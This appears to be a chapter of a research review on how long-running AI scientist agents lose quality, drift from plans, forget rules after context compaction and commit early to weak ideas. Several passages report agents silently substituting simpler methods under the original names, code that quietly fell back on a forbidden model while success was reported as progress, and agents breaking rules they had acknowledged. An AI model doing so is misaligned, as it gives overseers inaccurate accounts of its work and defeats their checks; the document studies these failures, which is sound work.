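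For a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours (a working week), a constant failure rate would give a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, and a *k* of 0.6 would give about two minutes. Ord considers such figures deeply uncertain, because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. The 50% horizons are also uncertain, because they depend on estimates of how long humans take to complete the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time.

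METR says that its time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. A 40-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can be left alone for 40 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the work an AI scientist system does in parallel splits up this way, and a system can do months' worth of it without being able to handle a single task that takes months.

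### Task length inside OpenAI

METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas a researcher's daily work depends on a codebase and earlier decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers daily work that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the estimates had been 23% and 13%, as EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

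Longer tasks fail more often, but the increase is smaller than a constant failure rate would predict. If tasks in the upper band are typically twice as long, a constant rate would lower the success rate from 46% to about 21% in October and from 23% to about 5% in March. One possible reason for the smaller drop is that researchers hand over a long task only when it looks manageable. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so greater capability may not explain all of the improvement since March.

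The type of work affected success rates more than its length did. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. That gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two length bands.

OpenAI's earlier report, from September, measured success more loosely, counting tasks where a person had stepped in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The report's success charts also left out uncertain outcomes, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. If agents fail more often in cases that are hard to judge, the charts overstate the success rate.

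The results also look much weaker than forecasts based on METR's benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that estimates made by converting general benchmark scores into METR horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal 80% horizon. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of success. METR says its agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Research reports have to be judged as a whole, so internal figures like OpenAI's are probably the better guide to unattended research, despite the problem of selection.

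### Run length in Into the Unknown

These figures all relate success to the length of the task. Lee and colleagues instead looked at the length of the run, which varied widely in Into the Unknown because the agents had no time limit. Almost every submission failed outright, so the team measured quality by the share of rubric items passed.

The team used Somers' D to measure how quality relates to run length. Each pair of runs with different lengths scores +1 if the longer run has the higher pass rate, −1 if it has the lower one, and 0 if the two are equal. D is the average score over all such pairs, so it is positive if longer runs tended to have higher pass rates, negative if they tended to have lower ones, and 0 if there was no tendency either way. The team calculated D across different agents on the same problem, then averaged over the 15 problems. It also calculated D across each agent's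 runs on different problems, then averaged over the nine agents.

| Comparison | D for integrity items | D for direction items |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, different agents on the same problem | −0.31 (−0.45 to −0.17) | −0.32 (−0.45 to −0.19) |
| Hours, same agent on different problems | −0.02 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.14) |
| Steps, different agents on the same problem | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.07) |
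| Steps, same agent on different problems | 0.02 (−0.15 to 0.18) | 0.01 (−0.17 to 0.19) |

(95% confidence intervals in brackets.)

With few ties, a D of −0.32 means that the longer of two runs on the same problem had the lower pass rate about two-thirds of the time. Differences between agents could explain at least part of this, because the slower agents were also among the weaker ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a median of 19.5 hours and passed 52% of the direction items, while GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 2.9 hours and passed 75%. When runs from these two agents are compared, the longer one will usually have the lower pass rate, even if neither agent's work gets worse over time.

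Comparing each agent only with itself removes this problem, and the association nearly disappears. This result is more informative, but it doesn't show that length does no harm. Each agent's runs address different problems, and a hard problem may both take longer and produce a worse paper. Extra work may also improve the paper, which would push D the other way, so the two effects could cancel out. The intervals are also wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction.

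The agents also decided when to stop, except that they were restarted if they quit too early. An agent may finish early because it got a good result quickly, or keep going because it is having trouble, so a long run could accompany a poor result without causing it. Lee and colleagues claim only to have found no evidence that longer runs produce better submissions, and they expect future agents to make better use of extra time. To measure the effect of length directly, a tester would have to assign stopping times at random or grade drafts saved at several points in the same run.

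### Kosmos cycle by cycle

Mitchener and colleagues came closer to this by asking academic groups to assess Kosmos at cycles 5, 10 and 20 of a run. The groups reported that the number of valuable findings rose linearly with the number of cycles, up to 20. They also estimated how long the same findings would have taken them, and the average estimate was 6.1 months at cycle 20, roughly double that at cycle 5.

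The number of cycles had quadrupled in the meantime, so the later ones added less. If the first five cycles were worth about three months, each contributed around 0.6 months, and each of the next 15 contributed around 0.2. This is consistent with the linear growth in findings, because a straight line need not start at zero, and later findings may have been easier for a person to reach. The decline doesn't show that Kosmos was losing track of its work, because the most obvious analyses of a new dataset may be the most valuable, and a human team that did them first would see diminishing returns too.

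The figures in months are rough because the average comes from only seven estimates, made by the project's collaborators, with a standard deviation of 2.5 months. The team also made its own estimate, allowing 15 minutes for each paper read and two hours for each data analysis. For an average run of 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, that gives about 707 hours, or 4.1 working months. Both estimates describe the total amount of work, much of which could be divided into short tasks, so neither amounts to a time horizon of several months.

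A count of valuable findings also leaves out the false ones. Scientists checked 102 statements from three final Kosmos reports. They could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those based on the literature, but they judged only 57.9% of the interpretations that combined the two to be accurate. A long run with shared memory is supposed to make such combinations possible.

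A conclusion that depends on several others is likely to be less accurate than any one of them. If an interpretation needs one correct analysis and one correct literature claim, and the errors are independent, both will be correct about 70% of the time. The observed 57.9% is lower, but it comes from only 19 statements (11 correct), too few to tell whether Kosmos makes additional errors when it combines results. All the statements came from final reports, so they don't indicate whether accuracy changed between cycle 5 and cycle 20.

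### Co-Scientist's rising ratings

Hypotheses from late in a run of Google's Co-Scientist had higher Elo ratings than early ones, which appears to show how quality changes over time. Elo ratings are used to predict who will win a match. In the standard formula, hypothesis A beats hypothesis B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)), where *R* is the rating. A hypothesis rated 1400 should therefore beat one rated 1200 about 76% of the time.

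The ratings are relative, because in standard Elo the winner gains the points that the loser loses. Some hypotheses would rise to the top even if every one in the pool were false. The wins also depend on a language model's judgment, and the system revises hypotheses using feedback from models. The curve could rise because revisions improve the science, or because they make hypotheses more persuasive to this kind of judge, for example by adding detail and more confident wording.

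The curve does provide evidence that the search was working as its designers intended, because late hypotheses tended to score higher than early ones by the system's own standard. An operator could also use the curve to detect problems, since a fall would mean that something had gone wrong even by that standard. To find out whether the ideas themselves were improving, someone outside the system would have to compare early and late hypotheses without knowing which were which, or test both in the laboratory.

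### Decline, plateau and growing noise

Long runs can degrade in several ways that call for different responses. In a decline, the work is worse at hour 12 than at hour six, perhaps because the agent has overwritten a correct analysis or dropped a condition from the method. The operator's best response is to return to the earlier version, if the harness saved it. A grader can test for a decline directly by assessing both versions without knowing their order. Neither the time horizons nor the comparisons in *Into the Unknown* provide this test, and the total number of valuable findings can keep growing while the average quality falls.

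When a run plateaus, its results stop improving but it keeps costing money. The estimates of expert time for Kosmos suggest that it was approaching a plateau, although its returns had only diminished by cycle 20, not disappeared. A plateau may mean that the agent has answered the question as well as the data allow, or that it has committed to a poor approach and is only refining it. In the second case, several shorter runs with different starting points may be a better use of the budget than one long run.

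A longer run can also produce more false statements along with more true ones, even if its accuracy stays the same. At the 79.4% accuracy that scientists found for Kosmos, a set of 50 statements would contain about 10 false ones and a set of 200 about 41, and a person would have more statements to check. If accuracy falls later in the run, false statements make up a larger share of the total. Suppose the first half of a run produces 100 statements, 80 of them true, and the second half produces another 100, 60 of them true. The second half adds 60 true statements but triples the total number of false ones from 20 to 60. Whether it was worth running depends on how much work it takes to tell the true statements from the false ones.

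## How a run loses its goal and its instructions

A run can go wrong without its scores falling if the agent ends up doing a different project from the one in its instructions. In implementation drift, the agent meets an obstacle and replaces the planned method with a simpler one. In instruction drift, it follows explicit instructions less and less as the run goes on.

### How a tree search became an actor-critic

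*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine learning idea into a paper with little human help. Six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluations, revisions and outlines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the papers. All of them worked from one shared folder of project files. Only one attempt produced a finished paper. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors, accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 submissions. The other three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and Trehan and Chopra list implementation drift among the main causes of each failure.

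One of the failed projects proposed a new idea, which was to train a world model and a planner together. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action, so that the planner can try out actions in the model before taking one. The project would combine a world model for environments that involve chance with differentiable tree search. This method explores branching sequences of actions, and errors in the final choice can be traced back through the search to correct both the world model and the planner.

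Claude Code wrote a planner that handled one state of the environment at a time, but its training loop passed in whole batches of states. The mismatch caused errors and multiplied the work by the batch size. After an hour, the run had completed less than 1% of its training steps, and then hit the time limits of Modal, the cloud service running it. Claude Code could have fixed the batching, or saved the training state and resumed after each timeout. Instead, it treated the slowness as a fault in the method and rewrote the training script around an actor-critic, a standard design in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out. The rewrite removed the tree search, which was half of the original idea.

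Claude Code described the new script as preserving the project's core idea of joint training, and the method kept its old name, "Stochastic-DTS" (DTS stands for differentiable tree search). The evaluation agent noticed that the name no longer fitted the algorithm, but it approved of the drift, calling the change pragmatic and technically sound and recommending that it be documented.

Claude Code announced a new strategy and gave reasons for it, so it had not forgotten the plan. The plan was also partly to blame, because the planning agents judged the project feasible within six hours on one GPU, with a search-depth setting of 50,000, even though an outside expert had warned about the amount of computation. Fixing the batching might not have been enough. If a plan can't be carried out within its limits, something has to change, but the agent could have stopped to ask whether the remaining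 experiment still addressed the question.

An agent can also drift without a long history. In a project on agents that cooperate in the card game Hanabi, the model had to write the whole implementation in a single file. In two runs it wrote a simplified prototype instead of the full one, once with a note that the program was not expected to play well. Long runs make the problem worse because more later work builds on whatever the agent substituted.

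A second world-model project shows this build-up. It needed an existing system called Dreamer as a baseline for the new method. The prompt mentioned modern machine learning practices, so the system rewrote Dreamer in a different framework. The new version used zeros instead of the environment's rewards, so the part of Dreamer that estimates future rewards had nothing to learn from. Another line of code prevented the new training signal from reaching the component it was meant to train. The run continued through plotting and evaluation anyway. The evaluation agent eventually found that the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison with it meaningless.

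The successful project also changed its goal, but openly. It first tested whether inconsistent answers from a language model reveal a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. When the first experiment failed, the revision agent replaced the original five hypotheses with seven new ones about why the method fails, and the paper answers that new question. The project shows how a run can change direction without misleading readers. It isn't evidence that written revisions prevent drift, because Trehan and Chopra had picked the project for its feasibility and it involved data analysis rather than training a complex model.

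The study is good evidence of how drift happens but not of how often it happens, because it covers four ideas, uses models from 2025, and relies on the team's observations rather than systematic measurement.

### Why later stages accept the substitute

An agent that takes over after a run has switched methods finds code, results and notes that all fit the new method. The original plan may be available, but most of the agent's context reflects the new method.

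In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used simulated stock trading to test how models respond to a context in which another model has already drifted from its goal. The system prompt told each model to maximise profit, while news and messages in the simulation pushed it toward lower emissions. On their own, all the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The team then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The models that drifted had the correct instruction in their context the whole time.

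In a related test, the goal changed partway through and GPT-4o-mini again handled the first part. Most of the models that took over recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old investments. A research agent could similarly plan its next experiment correctly but keep using a training script that had already drifted.

The trading simulation comes from an earlier study of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025), in which every agent drifted more when the task was long and the pressure was strong. The study also found evidence that agents increasingly copy the patterns in their context as it grows, which would explain why they have trouble recovering once that context contains drift. Both studies use artificial pressure, and Menon and colleagues got different results in a simulated emergency room. The two studies support the explanation for research runs but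 don't measure how often it applies.

### Forgotten settings and a paper without a motivation

Trehan and Chopra also saw their agents lose track of work as project files accumulated. When Claude Code implemented baselines, it often made up hyperparameters instead of looking up the planned ones, so experiments that should have been comparable ran under different conditions. It also misremembered functions it had written near the start and called them with the wrong inputs, so metric calculations stopped matching.

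The same thing happened in the write-up, where the agent drew on recent files and results and did not reopen the earliest versions of the idea and hypotheses. The resulting paper read like a list of experiments, with no explanation of why they were run. An automated check of the numbers would not have caught this, because every experiment in such a paper can be real and correctly reported.

In these cases the information was still in the project folder, but the agent did not look for it. A model may also not follow an instruction that is in view. In the Hanabi project, the model kept returning to an outdated software library despite instructions to use another. When an unrelated error occurred, it treated the newer library as the cause and switched back. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to the model's training data, in which the old library is common.

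*Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking compaction summaries, cites findings that models become less accurate as their context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there. This effect is known as context rot, and the reported losses range from 13.9% to 85%, depending heavily on the model and the test. It is one reason harnesses now routinely compact the context well before the window is full.

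### What compaction drops

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured what compaction summaries leave out. In one of their tests, ProgramBench, an agent receives a program it can run but not read, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The first message contains three rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation rather than a wrapper around the existing one. The harness, OpenCode, replaces the whole history with a summary at each compaction, so a rule stays in context only if the summary repeats it.

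On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The first compaction therefore dropped about a third of the rules, while the next nine dropped an average of only about 7% of the remaining rules each time (0.93⁹ ≈ 0.5). This makes the first summary the riskiest, and rules that it includes tend to survive for a while. These figures come from two programming tasks, and the models differed considerably.

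A rule that disappears from a summary is unlikely to come back because, as *RECAP* (2026) explains, each later compaction summarises the previous summary and the work done since. *RECAP* also points out that training gives models little feedback on individual summaries, because the reward comes at the end and depends on many other actions. Models probably get even less feedback on whether they kept a rule in the summary if that rule makes no difference to the final score.

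The goal is less likely to be lost than a prohibition, because an agent can often work out what it is building from its files, which usually contain no trace of what it was told not to do. Salle and colleagues found the same difference in records of real sessions between people and coding agents, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In a research run, the instructions at risk would include "do not tune on the test data", "keep the baseline unchanged" and "try several approaches before choosing one". Such an instruction may be lost within hours if a person gives it only once, in the opening message.

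Test scores may not show what an agent loses when it compacts its history into a summary. Salle and colleagues varied how much text could accumulate before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run, compared with at most twice at the highest. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest setting. Saving the full history to a file before each summary did not improve scores. One likely reason is that an agent won't check the file unless it suspects something is missing.

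Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which user constraints, such as not deleting emails without confirmation, survived compaction only about 17% of the time. The test used mostly open-weight models with shorter context windows and cut the histories off artificially, so it may understate how often constraints survive in current systems. Losing a constraint also doesn't always lead to a violation, because the agent may never have a reason to violate it.

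### Broken rules in the six-day runs

The agents in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged several rules early in their runs and later broke them.

One rule barred agents from writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The team added it after pilot runs in which agents settled on an approach too soon. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The TabPFN agent kept exploring into the second day but committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

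The team also gave each agent one $60 credit for refine.ink, the strongest of the outside AI reviewing tools, but only one agent used it. Both papers exceeded the abstract length limit and ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine. NeurIPS would have rejected them for this without review.

Kirgis and colleagues blame context rot during compaction. This explanation fits the page limit well, because the agents read the limit at the start and needed it days later. It fits the exploration rule less well, because the Personas agent had been working for only five hours and had written the longer period into its own plan. That agent may have remembered the rule and decided that its early results were good enough. Either cause could explain the unused review credit.

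The Codex rerun, which repeated the instructions on every turn, could have helped separate these explanations. It reproduced nearly all of the failures, including poor formatting, but Kirgis and colleagues do not report separately whether the agent broke the same rules. To test for forgetting, they could have asked the agent to state the page limit just before it submitted the paper. If it stated the right limit and still submitted ten pages, compaction would not be the cause.

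### Drift in Agon

*AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes implementation drift in a system that runs many research projects in parallel. A scientist agent plans the experiments, a coder agent carries them out, and an auditor agent checks the work. When a training loop times out, the coder concludes that the method is too slow and substitutes a simpler one instead of looking for a bug. It doesn't tell the scientist, which goes on interpreting the results as if they came from the planned method. Sun and colleagues write that the change is invisible unless someone compares the code with the plan.

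This resembles what happened in Trehan and Chopra's tree-search project, but it is weak independent confirmation because the list of failures in *AGON* closely follows theirs, including the unconsulted hyperparameters and the paper that reads like a list of experiments. *AGON* does not cite them. Its appendix has more specific evidence, although the Agon system itself generated the text.

One project in the appendix tested whether a router, a program that chooses which of several robot-control models to use for a task, could beat the best single model by choosing only among weaker ones. For weeks, the system trained a version that could also choose the best model, and the code silently switched to that model whenever the router was unsure. The scientist agent reported the resulting success rates as progress. People noticed that the rates were implausibly high and traced them to the code,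 and about ten rounds of work had to be discarded.

People had also written four research directions into the file that recorded the project's current state. Later updates could overwrite such entries without warning, and the system carried out none of the four. So an instruction stored in a file is protected from compaction, but an agent that rewrites the file can still erase it.

The project then started writing a paper before it had met the conditions people had set, while its results files contained only placeholders. When Sun and colleagues gave a single model a snapshot of the project and asked it only to decide the next step, the model immediately identified the unmet conditions. The information was still in the files, so the system's agents could have found it too, but each had left the check to another.

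### The system that ran psychology studies

Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) report a more successful case in *Closing the empirical loop*. Their system produced three papers on visual working memory, mental rotation and mental imagery, using data from an online experiment with 288 human participants. Each study took about 17 hours, not counting data collection, and roughly half of that time went into data analysis. Wehr and colleagues say the system reasoned for more than 12 hours without "conceptual drift".

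The researchers did not measure drift directly, and several of them work for Explore Science, the company that owns the system. They do have some supporting evidence. They repeated one study five times from the same research question, and all five repeats reached the same broad conclusions, although the analyses differed considerably. They also published the plans, code and outputs, so others can check them.

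Wehr and colleagues' system differed from Trehan and Chopra's in several ways. Before seeing any data, it wrote a pre-registration, a document that sets out the hypotheses, the rules for excluding data and the planned analyses. A validation agent then checked the analysis plan against the pre-registration, whereas Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agent compared the work with the hypothesis only after the experiment had run. Wehr and colleagues' system also had a master agent that coordinated the study and delegated each stage to other agents. The system kept detailed material in files, and review agents checked each stage.

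The work was also easier to carry out as planned. People supplied validated cognitive tests in a ready-made online program and launched the experiment themselves. The analysis was demanding but used established statistical methods, whereas the tree-search project had to get a new, compute-heavy algorithm working. Implementation drift starts when a run hits an obstacle, so the easier task may explain the better result as much as the design does.

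No experiment separates the two explanations. Wehr and colleagues removed the memory system, which retrieves and stores literature. The outputs then contained an average of six invented references, up from none, and mostly omitted recent work. This shows that the memory system helped with references, but not that it kept the study on its original question.

Some drift still made it into the papers. One paper gave 70% as the pre-registered threshold and 65% as the implemented one, and another gave different numbers of participants in different sections. When a statistical model failed to produce a stable solution, the system switched to another approach. Wehr and colleagues count this as adaptability, and Claude Code's switch to an actor-critic could be described the same way. Such changes should be judged by whether the new method still answers the question and whether the paper reports the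 change.

Staying on course also does harm if the course is wrong. Wehr and colleagues found that conceptual errors from the early stages survived several rounds of checking because later agents built on them. A highly coherent system can keep a mistaken assumption for the whole run.

### Comparing the result with the plan

A reviewer can find drift by comparing the final code, settings and claims with the first saved version of the plan and the full text of the instructions, since the agents may have changed later summaries and state files. The reviewer first splits the plan and instructions into separate commitments, which cover each part of the method and every dataset, baseline, setting, limit and prohibition. For each commitment, the reviewer then finds the code that carries it out, the value recorded in the log of the run that produced the reported result, and the sentence in the paper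 that describes it.

| Planned | What happened | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Train a world model through a tree search | Claude Code substituted an actor-critic | The training script, which no longer contains the search |
| Train the Dreamer baseline on real rewards | The code passed in zeros | The reward values during training |
| Choose only among the weaker robot models | The code fell back on the strongest one | Every path through the selection code |
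| Apply a 70% threshold | The analysis used 65% | The analysis settings and the pre-registration |
| Keep the paper to nine pages | Content ran onto a tenth | The finished PDF |

Names are unreliable, as "Stochastic-DTS" shows, so the checker has to read the code to see what a function does. It also has to read the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra found that their evaluation agent missed obvious failures when it relied instead on reports the agents wrote during the experiment.

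A reviewer can mark each commitment as kept, changed with a recorded reason, changed without one, or missing. Recorded reasons still need checking, because an agent can give a sensible reason for a change that removes the point of the experiment. The reviewer can then trace each main claim in the paper back to the commitment it is supposed to test. In the tree-search project, tracing a claim about the benefits of tree search would have led to a script that contained no tree search.

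If the checker finds a difference and the agent repairs it, the checker has to repeat the comparison on the new code. In the router project, the coder removed one fallback path to the strongest model but left another, which was removed only after people read the code themselves.

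## Repetition and early commitment to one idea

An AI scientist system can follow its instructions and still spend most of a run on one poor idea. People often call this repetition, a word that covers several problems. Separate runs can produce nearly identical ideas, an agent can redo finished work, or it can keep making small revisions to a failed approach. The evidence from long runs is strongest for the last problem.

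### Similar ideas from separate runs

To avoid duplicates within a run, the AI Scientist shows the model all its previous ideas in full before it writes the next one, according to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a study of how AI systems generate research ideas. In tree-search mode, the system also prompts the model for a proposal that differs from the earlier ones. Neither these safeguards nor the literature search compares one run with another, so two runs on the same theme can produce nearly the same idea without the system detecting it. Template mode also narrows the range of ideas, because Lu and colleagues designed it to propose variations or extensions of ideas already in its archive.

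Overlap between runs matters more when runs are cheap, and *The AI Scientist* (2024) reported that its system produced papers for less than $15 each. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) gives a rough sense of the scale, although it studied product ideas rather than research. It estimated that repeating one prompt could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas and that 13.8% of the ideas generated were repeats. If all 3,700 were equally likely, two runs of 100 ideas each would have about three in common, and ten such runs would have about 120 matching pairs across runs. Models produce some ideas more often than others, so the actual overlap would be larger.

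Changing the prompt made the ideas more varied at first, but the advantage had disappeared by about 750 ideas. The new prompt instructed the model to list 100 short titles first, then make them bolder and more different from each other. In about 15% of attempts, the model left its list unchanged, describing it as bold enough.

Separate runs share no record, so repetition across them is not a loss of coherence. An operator who wants variety from many runs has to compare the ideas they produce outside the runs.

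### Finished work done again

Redoing finished work would be a clearer sign of lost coherence, but there is little evidence on how often it happens. It is not among the five main failures Kirgis and colleagues report from their six-day runs, or the three recurring behaviours Lee and colleagues report in *Into the Unknown*. The AI Scientist's tree search records which hyperparameters and ablations it has already tested to avoid repeating them.

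Some repetition is deliberate, such as rerunning an experiment with a new random seed, so a check for redone work should look for runs with the same code, data, settings and seed as an earlier run. Forgotten failures are probably harder to catch than forgotten successes, because an abandoned attempt may leave no results file. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) argue that systems following a single line of research struggle to preserve knowledge of failed directions, which is one reason to let several teams of agents search in parallel.

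### Two six-day timelines

The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues show how agents settle on an idea too early. The Personas agent had meant to compare three methods, but it tried one quickly, saw some basic positive results and ignored the other two. It stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours.

The agent had also planned a bolder claim, that the personality traits it trained into a model would carry over to behaviours it had not trained for. It dropped this claim when an early test found no effect, then used its computing power to confirm the negative finding on larger models and a second model family. A later comparison with a rival method given the same training budget overturned the paper's main claim.

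The TabPFN agent considered six approaches to its accuracy alarm and rejected all of them within the first fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no such alarm could exist and never changed direction again, taking a paper that made this argument through ten rounds of review and revision.

The Personas agent stopped exploring methods because it had found one that seemed to work, while the TabPFN agent stopped because it had found none. An instruction to keep looking until something works might have helped the TabPFN agent, but the Personas agent would have satisfied it within hours and still stopped early.

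Both agents had resources to spare, with the Personas agent using just over a third of its token budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work much more slowly. They also cite a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard that someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out.

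The rerun of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the opposite problem. The agent spent most of its time trying different hypotheses and started scaling up a candidate only after using most of its token budget. It had a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper, enough for only a couple of revisions. Agents therefore don't always commit early, even on the same question, but a long exploration also fails if it leaves too little money to test the best candidate properly.

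### How weak tests favour safe ideas

According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents always began with their most ambitious hypothesis. They tested it on small datasets with underpowered methods, which were likely to miss a real effect, then rejected it and moved on to something safer. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, wrote in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

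A weak test usually shows no effect, whether or not the idea is good. That outcome counts against a claim that a method works, but it appears to support a claim that no method works. An agent that relies on weak tests will therefore tend to end up with a negative result.

Suppose each of six approaches has a 20% chance of working, and a quick test passes only 40% of working approaches and no bad ones. If all six fail the test, there is still a 57% chance that at least one works. With a test that passes 90% of working approaches, that chance falls to 14%.

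Six failures are also not many for research. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and tries to improve on its method. Its developers generated about ten ideas for each paper to get one that worked. People filtered out some of the others, and the rest did not beat the original method. If one idea in ten succeeds, six attempts in a row will fail 53% of the time, and an agent needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. The TabPFN agent spent an average of about two hours and 20 minutes on each approach, so it had time for about a dozen more even if each took four times as long.

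It may still have been right to reject the six signals it tried. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, wrote that in his experience those signals do not work, but he objected to generalising from a few failures. Agents in the 936-agent study often made this mistake. Maier reports that in 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results, the agents treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

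### Fifteen rounds without an acceptance

In the shadow evaluations, the subagent that reviewed the agents' drafts warned them about many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and it never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds. For example, it told the TabPFN agent that a null result from six hand-designed statistics did not rule out an advantage, which is close to Nguyen's main criticism.

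The agents mostly answered fundamental objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This made the papers more honest, and Nguyen praised how thoroughly the TabPFN paper documented its limitations. But the caveats could not fix the experiments, and they made the papers harder to read. In its last review of the Personas paper, the subagent criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". Africa also found it hard to tell what the agent had done because the paper was so heavily hedged.

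The agents sometimes responded with new experiments. After its paper scored 3 out of 10 in the first review, the Personas agent ran a series of stronger tests that the reviewer had asked for. When it received the 24-hour extension, it spent nine hours testing a new method on three GPUs, but the method failed decisively. That test, on the last day, was the closest either agent came to a new direction.

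The reviews may have encouraged small revisions. They listed the most serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. The usual verdict was "Weak Reject", which suggests a paper close to acceptance, whereas the human experts rejected both papers outright. A harsher verdict might have led the agents to start again. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, even recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

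Constant rejection also gives an agent little information about whether a revision helped. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the reviewing subagent could recognise a good paper or would have rejected any paper, because neither agent produced a good one to test it on.

The harness let the agents start over easily by launching subagents whose context contained nothing about the failing approach. The agents routinely used subagents for other work, but rarely for this. The crashes described earlier did not give the main agent a fresh start either, because after each one it returned to project files that held its work on the existing approach.

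The study's co-authors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or the agent's failure to revise its early beliefs. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times without improving, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned. If research agents have the same weakness, a better record of past failures will not be enough, because the agent also has to draw the right lesson from them.

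### Accepting a shortfall in Into the Unknown

Lee and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a larger sample of 64 randomly chosen runs, covering all nine agents. In the records of 34 runs, they found what they call insufficient backtracking, where an agent recognises that it has not met a requirement but documents the shortfall or goes ahead with an inferior solution instead of trying to fix the problem. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 41% and 65%.

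In one of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on an 80/20 split of the data but did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also missed the target for learning from few examples and performed worse on all three new materials used to test transfer. The agent then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its experimental records were complete, rather than returning to the method or trying another.

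The agents had no time limit, so a deadline cannot explain this decision. But the figure of 34 includes agents that stopped too soon, so it does not measure the endless revision seen in the shadow evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol's runs were the shortest of the nine agents'. Some of the scientists' targets may also be impossible to reach, since nobody had solved these problems before. In that case, an agent that stops after a serious effort and reports the shortfall has done nothing wrong scientifically, even if it has failed the task.

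### Crowding around an early leader

Adding agents does not guarantee more variety. In controlled trials from the 936-agent study, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring, according to Maier. Maier's summary does not give the size of the effect.

Early scores are unreliable. When many agents run quick tests, the highest score is usually partly due to luck, and an approach that needs more development will look worse than it is. If all the agents then copy the leader, they won't find out whether another approach was better. The AI Scientist's tree search runs a similar risk within a single run because it carries only one node forward from each stage. An operator with several agents can reduce the pressure to copy by hiding scores until each agent has tested its own approach fairly.

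### A task that required a paper

The design of the shadow evaluations may have contributed to the negative papers. The agents had to produce a paper, so an agent with six failed approaches had an obvious reason to write about the failures. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this may have influenced the TabPFN agent, but they say a human researcher might have gone back much earlier, while there was still time and money for an alternative.

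The requirement to write a paper explains why the agent wrote something, but not why it stopped looking with about 110 hours left. It explains even less about the Personas agent, which abandoned two of its three methods after a positive result. A tester could measure the requirement's effect by repeating the task and also allowing, for example, a short report that the agent found no publishable answer. If agents still settled on one idea within hours, the requirement would not be the main cause.

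### Plotting approaches against time

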